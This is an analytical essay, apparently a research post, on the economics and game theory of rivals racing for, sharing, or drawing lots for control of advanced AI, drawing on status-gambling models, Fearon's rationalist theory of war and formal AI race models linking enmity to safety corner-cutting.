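In *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (2003), Becker, Murphy and Werning gave a different reason for gambling, which is closer to the case of two rivals dividing an AI. They assumed that each person gains less from each extra unit of consumption, that the number of high positions is fixed, and that a high position makes extra consumption more enjoyable because it gives access to clubs, friends and other costly things. Their example has two people and two positions, one high and one low, and uses a diagram without numbers.

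Suppose each person starts with 50 units of consumption, and consuming c units gives utility √c in the low position and 2√c in the high one.

1. They could trade without any risk. One buys the high position from the other for 30 units, which leaves the high-status person with 20 units and the low-status person with 80. Both have a utility of about 8.9, so neither envies the other.
2. But this puts the goods in the wrong place. A unit is worth more to someone in the high position, and that person has the fewest units.
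3. Their average utility is highest when one more unit would be worth the same to either of them. That happens when the high-status person has 80 units and the low-status person has 20, which gives them utilities of about 17.9 and 4.5.
4. Nobody would choose to be the one with 20 units and the low position. An even lottery between the two bundles, however, is worth about 11.2 to each of them beforehand. That is more than the 8.9 they could have for certain, so both want the lottery.

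If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the riskless trade is worth exactly one third. Neither person likes risk in consumption, but they gamble because they can't split the high position and because the other prize is worth more to whoever holds that position.

The argument depends on how status and goods interact. If they are complements, as Becker and colleagues assume, the winner should get more of both. If high status made extra goods less valuable, a lottery could still help, but the loser should get more of the goods. Control of an AI could fit either case. A government that wants to reshape the world would have more use for resources if it had sole control, while one that wants the honour of leading might be happy to let its rival have most of the output.

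When two people start with unequal wealth, a lottery over the same two bundles gives the richer one a better chance of winning. Once that person is rich enough to have the winning bundle without a lottery, neither gains from holding one. So two principals may accept a lottery when they are equally placed, but a front-runner with a large lead may have no reason to.

These economists disagree about whether gambling over status is good for society. In the market that Becker and colleagues describe, people who want a high position must pay for it, and a planner maximizing total happiness would choose the same unequal result. In Robson's model, a winner lowers others' positions without compensating them, so individuals can gamble in ways that leave society worse off. If two principals agreed to draw lots for an AI, both would at least have accepted the risk. Countries and companies outside the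 agreement would have to live with the result without having accepted the risk or been compensated.

### Why equality can be unstable

Ray and Robson asked what happens over many generations. In their model, families save and invest with diminishing returns, so poorer families catch up and wealth tends to become equal. That equality makes gambling tempting. If everyone has 100 units, a person could make a fair bet with a 99% chance of winning 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 99. The person would almost certainly end up with 101 units and outrank everybody else. Because everyone has the same temptation, equality can't last unless people stop caring about rank. Ray and Robson get this result without any special assumption about how utility curves with status. They also find that the gambling generally leaves people worse off than they could have been.

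Two partners sharing an AI differ from a crowd of equal families, but they would face the same temptation if even a slight lead counted as being first. Each would then favor a side project that would very probably put it just ahead and very rarely cost it nearly everything, even if it didn't want sole control. The partners might therefore choose parity over a lottery and still undermine that parity with many small gambles.

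In a special case where people care only about status and each investment yields more than the last, Ray and Robson find an equilibrium with no gambling, because the families in their model never become equal. AI development might resemble this case if better systems help build the next ones faster. The gap between rivals would then grow without any of them gambling.

### Unequal prizes

Most of this work implies that people gamble most in equal societies, and that those in the middle gamble more than those at the bottom. Hopkins (2018) points out in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* that the evidence suggests the opposite. Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found more risk-taking in more unequal countries, and studies of sport and finance have found that contestants who fall behind take more risks.

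Hopkins reconciles theory and evidence by separating inequality of starting wealth from inequality of rewards. In the model, people with different amounts of wealth spend part of it competing and are rewarded according to how they place. They gamble more when starting wealth is more equal, because a small gain lifts a contestant past many others, and when rewards are more unequal, because each place gained is worth more. More unequal countries may have more risk-taking because their rewards are further apart, and the gambling then makes wealth more unequal too.

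In an earlier version of the paper, Hopkins (2012) gives an example in which wealth is spread evenly from 1 to 5 units. When rewards run from 0.25 to 0.75, everyone avoids risk. When they run from 0.1 to 0.9, with the same average, everyone with less than about 2.44 units wants to gamble. The poorest contestants are the most likely to gamble, because they expect almost no reward and so have little to lose and much to gain from a better place. This can be true even of contestants who would be rich in another society.

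The gamblers in Hopkins's model, like the workers in Lazear and Rosen's contests, need not value winning for its own sake. A laggard in AI that takes wild risks may therefore be responding to the prize, so its gambling is poor evidence of a winner-take-all preference. Two evenly matched rivals who expect the first superintelligence to take everything meet both conditions that encourage gambling in Hopkins's model.

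Softening defeat can make two rivals who could have parity less cautious. It makes a laggard more cautious, since a guaranteed minimum improves what it can expect without gambling. Suppose one of the two rivals values sole control at 100, parity at 60 and subordination at 0, so that v is 0.6 and it prefers to share. If a treaty guaranteed the loser of a lottery goods worth 30 to it, v would fall to 30/70, or about 0.43, and the rival would prefer the lottery, because losing would be less bad while parity would be no better than before.

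### Whether states and firms have had enough power

The case for expecting a high v starts with individuals' preferences. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) find it plausible that typical people have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in power". They argue that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone with linear returns to power would be indifferent.

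The example is persuasive largely because the life at stake is one's own. Losing control of it is a disaster, and controlling nine strangers does little to make up for that. The example shows that people value the first unit of power far more than the next nine, which is a threshold at a low level of power. It is weaker evidence about someone who already controls their own life and is choosing between modest power over others and a chance of much more.

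*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to governments. It suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because it considers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources worth more than a 20% chance of all of them. A state's territory and independence are something like a person's own life. If 20% is enough to protect them, the guarantee is worth more to any government that mainly wants to be left alone. It is not worth more to a government with linear returns, which would be indifferent, or to one that regards 20% as defeat.

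James Fearon made a related assumption in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. He compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until the state and the regime are gone, and he doubted that many leaders had been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. This is a good argument against a habit of gambling, but a weaker one against a single lottery for permanent control of the most powerful technology in the world, because the winner would never have to bet again.

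A state's v also depends on whose preferences count as the state's. Most citizens may want little more than security and prosperity, which an equal share of a productive AI could provide, so a government that acted on their wishes would have a high v. Leaders may care more about power, since people with little interest in it seldom compete for high office. A leader who expects to lose office anyway may also see less difference between parity and defeat than the citizens do.

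A firm's owners can differ in the same way. An investment fund with small stakes in every large AI developer barely minds which one wins, so it has little reason to insure any of them against losing. A founder with most of their wealth and reputation in one company has much more to lose, but might still prefer the lottery if they would count a tie as failure.

Bostrom and colleagues give another reason not to rely on what is typical. They note that a firm or country may be too committed to one industry to spread its risks, and that some actors will choose to take large gambles. Any of these that succeeds could overtake even the richest and most careful of the others. Such actors may be more common among the front-runners in an AI race than in a random sample of people, because a cautious company is less likely to have spent so much on trying to build superintelligence.

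Even a cautious party will prefer to share only while it is unsure of winning. Bostrom and colleagues argue that nobody now knows who will build advanced AI, or when, so it is in most parties' interest to insure one another against losing. As that uncertainty shrinks, the leader's chance of winning rises and may exceed its v. Leaving aside the costs of a race, a government with v = 0.8 would choose parity if its chance of winning were 50% but refuse it at 85%, even if it valued being first no more than before.

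## Why rivals compete when a lottery would cost both less

A race carries risks that a lottery doesn't, and these make it worth less even to a party that expects to win. On the scale where sole control is worth 1 and subordination 0, the value of a contest to one party is

(1 − c)p + cD

Here c is the chance that the contest ruins both sides, for example because neither keeps control of the technology. If that doesn't happen, the party wins with probability p. D is the value the party puts on ruin, which is 0 if ruin is no worse than subordination and negative if it is worse. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the harm from losing control of the AI can exceed the benefit of winning, which would put D below −1.

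Suppose a party values parity at 0.4 and a contest has a 10% chance of ruining everyone:

| Option | Value if D = 0 | Value if D = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Contest at even odds | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Contest that the party thinks it has a 70% chance of winning | 0.63 | 0.53 |

At even odds, the fair lottery is worth more than the contest in both columns. In general, a lottery with the same odds as the contest is worth c(p − D) more, which here is 0.05 or 0.15. Both sides gain, so two evenly matched rivals who each want sole control should prefer a coin toss to a contest.

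If each rival thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, however, each values the contest at 0.53 even when D is −1, and refuses the fair draw. Changing the odds of the draw won't help, because each would want at least a 53% chance, and their chances can't add up to more than 100%. At least one rival must be overestimating its chances in the race. If the true odds are even, both have turned down a draw worth 0.5 for a contest worth 0.35.

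How much optimism this takes depends on the risk of ruin, c, and the value a party places on ruin, D. With c at 10% and D at −1, a party turns down the fair draw if it rates its chances of winning above two thirds. With c at 2%, the threshold falls to about 53%. With c at 10% and D at −5, even a party certain of winning if ruin is avoided would prefer the draw, because competing would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to it and the draw is worth 0.5.

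These figures assume that a party can lower the risk of ruin by staying out of the race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe doesn't become less likely if one side waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible, partly because each side can influence what the other does.

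### The bargaining range

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so two sides that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it without fighting. A good explanation of war has to show what prevents such a bargain. The lack of a world government means that no one stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would choose something so destructive.

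In Fearon's example, two states can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize, A's share in the bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b.

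In Fearon's model, the width of the range is the combined cost of the war relative to what the states stand to gain, so the range narrows as they care more about winning. If the prize is control of a superintelligence, the money spent on racing for it may look trivial, and the range would then stay open mainly because of the risk of common ruin.

The result also depends on Fearon's assumption that leaders don't seek risk. Suppose the odds are even and war costs each side a fifth of the value of the whole prize:

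| Attitude to risk | Utility of a fraction x | Least each side would accept | Splits both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | √x | $9 | $9 to $91 |
| Neutral | x | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| Seeking | x² | about $55 | none |

Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and Fearon notes that such a range would then exist even if war had no costs. Risk-seeking can eliminate the range. Two evenly matched rivals with the same preferences have no acceptable split if they value parity less than fighting, which here is worth 0.3 (a 0.5 chance of winning minus a cost of 0.2). With the utility function x², parity is worth only 0.25. A strong enough wish to be first can therefore rule out every division of the prize, even when war is costly.

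### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon also considers that the bargaining range may disappear because the prize is indivisible. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which one set off the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this explanation logically sound but not very convincing. Most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other to give way, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Nobody seems to have suggested that the two claimants to the Spanish throne alternate, which Fearon attributes to convention and domestic politics rather than to the throne being indivisible.

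Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended the idea of drawing lots by pointing out that war is itself a way of allocating an indivisible prize by chance, and a wasteful one. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 48 to that state and 32 to its rival, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. Powell compares this to settling a lawsuit by arbitration, which suits both sides if their chances are about the same as in court and the fees are lower.

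The argument also covers leaders who like risk, an extension that Powell credits to Fearon. Such leaders would reject any split of the prize, but they would still prefer some lotteries to war, because a lottery offers the same gamble without the destruction. So a winner-take-all preference, even an extreme one, explains why a party would refuse parity but not why it would choose a contest over a lottery. Powell concludes that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. There are always lotteries that both sides would prefer to fighting, but they may be unable to commit to the result.

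Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested a simple version of such a draw in a laboratory experiment. Two players competed for an indivisible prize, but they could agree beforehand to settle it with a fair coin flip. In theory, players of similar strength should accept the flip, and a much stronger player should refuse it. In practice, the flip prevented only some of the conflicts between similar players, and it also reduced conflict between very unequal ones. The players were individuals and the stakes were presumably small, but the results suggest that people's willingness to accept such bargains only partly matches the theory.

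A stronger player that refuses a fair coin flip could still gain from a lottery whose odds reflect its strength. If one side has an 80% chance of winning a contest, c is 10% and D is 0, the contest is worth 0.72 to that side and 0.18 to the other. Both sides do better with any lottery that gives the stronger side between a 72% and an 82% chance of winning.

### Winning by luck

Powell's argument assumes that a prize is worth the same however a party gets it, which may not hold for parties who care about rank. Fearon mentions one exception, that states might enjoy fighting for its own sake. A milder and more likely exception is that they might value having beaten a rival. A developer that built the best AI would be admired for it, but one that won the right to build it in a coin toss might not be. Suppose a party values sole control at 1 if it wins a race but only 0.6 if it wins a draw. A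 fair draw is then worth 0.3, which is less than the even contest in either column of the first table. This is a truly positional reason to race, but it applies only if a party cares more about how it came first than about the risk of ruin.

Leaders may have personal reasons to prefer winning a contest to winning a lottery. In one of Powell's models, two factions compete for power within a state. Suppose the faction in office keeps 80% of the state's resources and must leave 20% for the other. A rival state offers a settlement worth 50 units, after which the governing faction has an even chance of staying in office, so it expects 25 units for itself. The faction could instead fight a war that destroys 10 of the 100 units at stake and gives the state an even chance of winning the rest. The state as a whole expects only 45 units from the war. But if victory gives the governing faction a 90%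 chance of staying in office, the faction expects about 33 units for itself, so it prefers to fight.

A lottery with the same odds would be even better for this faction, at 37 units, if winning it made the faction as safe in office as defeating the rival would. That seems doubtful, because voters often reward leaders who defeat a rival but would probably be less grateful for a lottery win. A leader who lost the lottery would also have signed the agreement that cost the country its independence.

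### Why both sides can expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In Fearon's example, if each side is sure of winning the $100, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. The two rivals who each expected a 70% chance of winning an AI race have the same problem.

Fearon asks how rational leaders could disagree in this way. Nationalism might cloud their judgment, or they might reason differently about a complicated world, but he counts neither as a fully rational explanation. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in assuming that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate. Their estimates can then differ only if each side knows things the other doesn't. But then each should also distrust its own estimate, and both would gain by sharing what they know, so Fearon still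 has to explain why they don't.

His answer is that each side has reasons to mislead the other. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose the advantage of surprise. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't have convinced the Russians by announcing this, and explaining how it meant to win might have ruined the plan.

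Rivals can also agree about their strength and still fight, because neither knows how much the other is willing to risk. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they wouldn't tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. A state can issue a warning it doesn't mean, so it may have to do something dangerous, such as mobilizing troops, to show that it is serious.

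Rivals can hide much about their AI capabilities. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can reveal the size of a data center but not which algorithms run in it, and that this problem will grow as developers keep their best models private for longer. A developer could correct a rival's overconfidence by showing it an unreleased system, but doing so might also help the rival catch up. Japan faced a similar dilemma in 1904.

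But sharing information doesn't always bring peace. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluding that it would rather fight than satisfy him. The essay likewise allows that learning more about a rival's AI might make a state more alarmed. Accurate information would correct two rivals' mutual optimism, but it could also prompt a desperate move by one that learned it was losing.

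### Promises that don't survive a change of power

Even rivals who agree about the odds may be unable to make a deal, because one of them will have reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight that either might lose, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

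States are in a similar position when whoever attacks first has a large advantage. No peace can hold if the gain in a side's chance of winning from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose each side's cost is a fifth of the prize and striking first raises A's chance of winning from 25% to 75%. That gain is worth half the prize, which is more than the combined cost of two fifths. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they usually narrow the bargaining range and make other problems more dangerous.

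A more common version arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the state waits until its rival's chance of winning has risen to 90%, the rival can demand 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving the state with 0.28. A state that cares about the long run will therefore fight now. If the rival's chance would rise only to 70%, waiting would leave the state with 0.44, and it would keep the peace.

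To avoid a war, the rising state would promise to ask for less later. But both sides know in advance that once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

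Powell shows that the gunslingers' problem and the rising rival are both cases of a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back from striking first lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Superintelligence might cause the largest and fastest shift of all. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war now and expects its rival to be certain of winning one later. If it waits, it can keep only a share equal to what a war would destroy, so it prefers to fight now if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than that, which suggests that a nuclear power would look for a less destructive option, such as sabotage or a faster program of its own.

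This is only partly reassuring. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars over such fears before. They think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the danger. But they also think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

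Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory explains why wars start but not how fighting solves the problem that caused them, since the survivors still can't trust each other's promises. The objection is weaker for a contest over sole control of AI, because only one side would be able to break a promise afterward.

### Holding the loser and the winner to a draw

Suppose two evenly matched rivals toss a coin for sole control. The day after, the loser still has all its laboratories, chips and armed forces, so it can resist the result, which the loser of a war is usually too weak to do. If it accepts the result, it gets subordination, worth 0. If it races anyway, it gets a contest worth 0.35 when c is 10% and D is −1, so it will race. It would accept the result only if its chance of winning a renewed race had fallen to about 11% or less, or if it considered ruin so bad (D below −4.5)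 that even odds weren't worth the risk.

The winner could try to make losing more bearable by promising the loser security and a share of the AI's output. Suppose the winner already has a head start, so the loser would have a 40% chance of winning a renewed race, which makes racing worth 0.26 to the loser. If the promise raised the value of subordination to 0.3 and the loser fully believed it, the loser would accept the draw. If the loser thought the winner was only 50% likely to keep its word, the promise would be worth 0.15, and the loser would race.

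It would have good reason for doubt. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a chance of over 50% that the only country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and notes that nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier treaties. This also weakens the advance agreement that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, since the loser's guaranteed 20% would depend on the winner's goodwill.

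*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use an advantage in advanced AI to destroy them. Promises are usually credible because breaking them brings a penalty, but any ordinary penalty would look small next to what a dominant state could gain. Foreign governments would have little power to retaliate, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest also point out that leaders get replaced, and that power may change those who remain.

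Making a sacrifice in advance to show restraint doesn't solve the problem either. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would make the same sacrifice, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about measures that would make aggression impossible, such as AI systems that would refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that the state had no other system in secret.

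They find restraint more feasible when adversaries are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain one, or that the United States would misuse it. Adversaries then need less reassurance, and those that expect to catch up need it only for a while. A lottery for sole control removes much of this uncertainty, because it is meant to settle who will dominate. The loser would need more reassurance than a country that was falling behind in a race.

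So rivals may be unable to rely on a draw even when it looks like the best option. If both sides know that the loser will race, agreeing to the draw only delays the contest. Without the draw, if D is −1, parity is worth 0.4 to each side and a contest 0.35, so both prefer parity. Neither would gain by leaving it for an open race at even odds, though a secret head start might tempt either. If D is 0, the contest is worth 0.45, and both would race. Parity is also a continuing burden. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of being ready to retaliate at any moment, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Rivals who shared an AI might have to watch each other for as long as the arrangement lasted, and one of them might come to prefer a single contest to constant monitoring.

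*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. That could make the result of a lottery enforceable, but both rivals would have to trust the AIs before either had won.

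## What models of AI races say about enmity and the size of the prize

The calculations so far have treated the risk of ruin, c, as fixed. In a race, it depends on how much the rivals cut corners, and they have more reason to do so when losing is worse. Several models describe this, each with a number for how bad it is to lose. Like the winner's advantage, W, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that number can represent what the winner takes from the loser, how much the loser hates to see the winner succeed, or both.

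### Enmity between teams

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

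A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. On the earlier scale, where sole control is worth 1 and subordination 0, the value of ruin, D, is −(1 − e)/e. D is 0 when enmity is 1, −1 when it is 0.5, and −9 when it is 0.1, so ruin is much worse than defeat when enmity is low.

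Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams start with the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
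2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either one reduces the danger by the same amount.

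Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering enmity by building trust and merging projects, so they seem to have hostility in mind. But a team without hostility would have the same e if it expected the winner to take its customers or territory. Trust would help such a team only if it changed what the winner would do. The model uses no data, and its results show only whether risk rises or falls when e, µ or n changes.

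The model also gives every team the same enmity. In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) let players put different values on winning a dangerous competition and found that in equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity. The most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. If AI races work this way, one developer with a winner-take-all preference could determine the activity level of others that have no such preference. Polborn also found that adding players beyond two makes them less reckless, which is the opposite of the result for teams that don't know their capabilities.

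### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

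In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. When both teams know both capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity e, which is just low enough to make the second team give up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

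A race can be dangerous even when enmity is low. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is 1, the chance of disaster falls only to about one in three as enmity approaches zero. The teams' scores are so close together that a team can overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, which makes the cut worthwhile even for a team that barely minds losing.

These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes this assumption in a two-player model with a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. The earlier model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite. For most values of the other parameters, more decisive races were at least as dangerous as less decisive ones.

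Public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was high. Rivals cut more corners when they learn that they are close and compete less when they learn that they are far apart. When decisiveness is low, so that a small lead guarantees little, the drop in competition is stronger.

Decisiveness is a property of the technology, separate from the size of the prize and the wish to win it, so a race can be very decisive even if the prize is small. Emery and colleagues found that enmity does more harm in a decisive race. It also does more harm when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

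*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that adjust their speed throughout the race and share a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk grows as the leading AI moves further past a rising safety threshold. Tied firms can both pause when slightly above the threshold, but they race when far beyond it. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy probably does harm here because the firms must see each other's progress to respond to it, whereas the teams in the earlier model choose their safety level only once.

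### A laggard that could still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies how enmity interacts with a state's position in the race. In its model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, which are the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* with 1 subtracted from each.

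Suppose the states are tied one level below mastery. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning safely later, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each, where e is enmity. Deploying a cautious, less powerful version now might end the race at once. If deploying ends the race with probability r and causes a disaster with probability δ, a state does better to deploy when re/2 is greater than δ. With r at 12.5% and δ at 1%, that happens when enmity exceeds 0.16, so a fairly small dislike of losing can be enough to make both states give up waiting for a safe technology.

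Stafford and colleagues found that a closer race can be more or less dangerous, depending on enmity and on what the laggard can do. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's best technology might work, it gambles at once, even though it knows too little to do so safely. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can match its earlier performance with a safer version. Higher enmity never reduced the risk in their model.

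Making the technology safer sometimes increased the overall risk of disaster. In one example with enmity e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and both wait if the chance is above about 20%. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous. This is less likely at high enmity, because states would already be deploying the riskier version, and the improvement would reduce the number of disasters.

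Stafford and colleagues treat e as a measure of both hostility and how desperate a state is to win. They think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might. Both countries would be behind, but Britain and Russia expect very different treatment from the United States, so the example doesn't show that Russia cares more about rank. The model also assumes that e is below 1, so neither state would prefer a disaster to losing.

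### Racing, pausing and the cost of catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, models a simpler choice. Each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe if it wins, or races, which leaves a 15% risk if it wins. As before, if there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C.

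Under a mutual pause, the sides still compete and the front-runner is still more likely to win, as in the earlier contest formula, but the winner's AI is safe. The pause therefore works much like a lottery weighted by each side's strength. The model has no outcome in which the sides share an AI, so it can't distinguish a state that would happily accept parity from one that would hate it.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, W is 1, C is 1 and σ, the uncertainty of the technology, is 0.1. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses gets 0.57, and the one that pauses gets 0.06. If both race, each gets about 0.28. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had paused. The model's formulas give these ranges for evenly matched states:

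| W | σ | Both race if C is | Both racing and both pausing are stable if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

The paper calls the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In the Trust range, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about the technology.

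The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states do the same thing. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This laggard resembles the frustrated one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In both models the two states mind losing to the same degree, and the laggard gambles because it is behind.

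W covers hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military power, so the result depends on both the prize and the preference. The payoffs are equivalent to those of Armstrong and colleagues, although the paper presents a C above 1 as a departure because it makes catastrophe worse than any defeat. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C gives 1 for the winner, 0 for catastrophe and 1 − W/(1 + C) for the loser, which are the earlier payoffs with enmity e equal to W/(1 + C). For example, W = 1 and C = 1 correspond to an enmity of 0.5. The Trust and Subversion worlds seem to come from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

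So only the ratio of W to 1 + C matters. If a government came to mind defeat twice as much, 1 + C would have to double to keep it as willing to pause. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the upside of winning may be overestimated, which would make W smaller and a pause easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, by contrast, that actors who see coming second as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards.

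The 15% risk is an assumption loosely based on surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as human extinction. They were asked about advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. The model also uses the 15% to set how much speed a racing state gains. If the figure were 5%, the value of C needed for evenly matched states to consider a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

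The paper argues that governments increasingly see C as high, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several of them set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows more concern about catastrophe, but not how large any government thinks C is compared with W. The model also treats each state as one actor that chooses once, and assumes that the race ends when either side succeeds.

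### Races for a commercial prize

Companies may race for money without hostility or concern for rank. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, if more firms split the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

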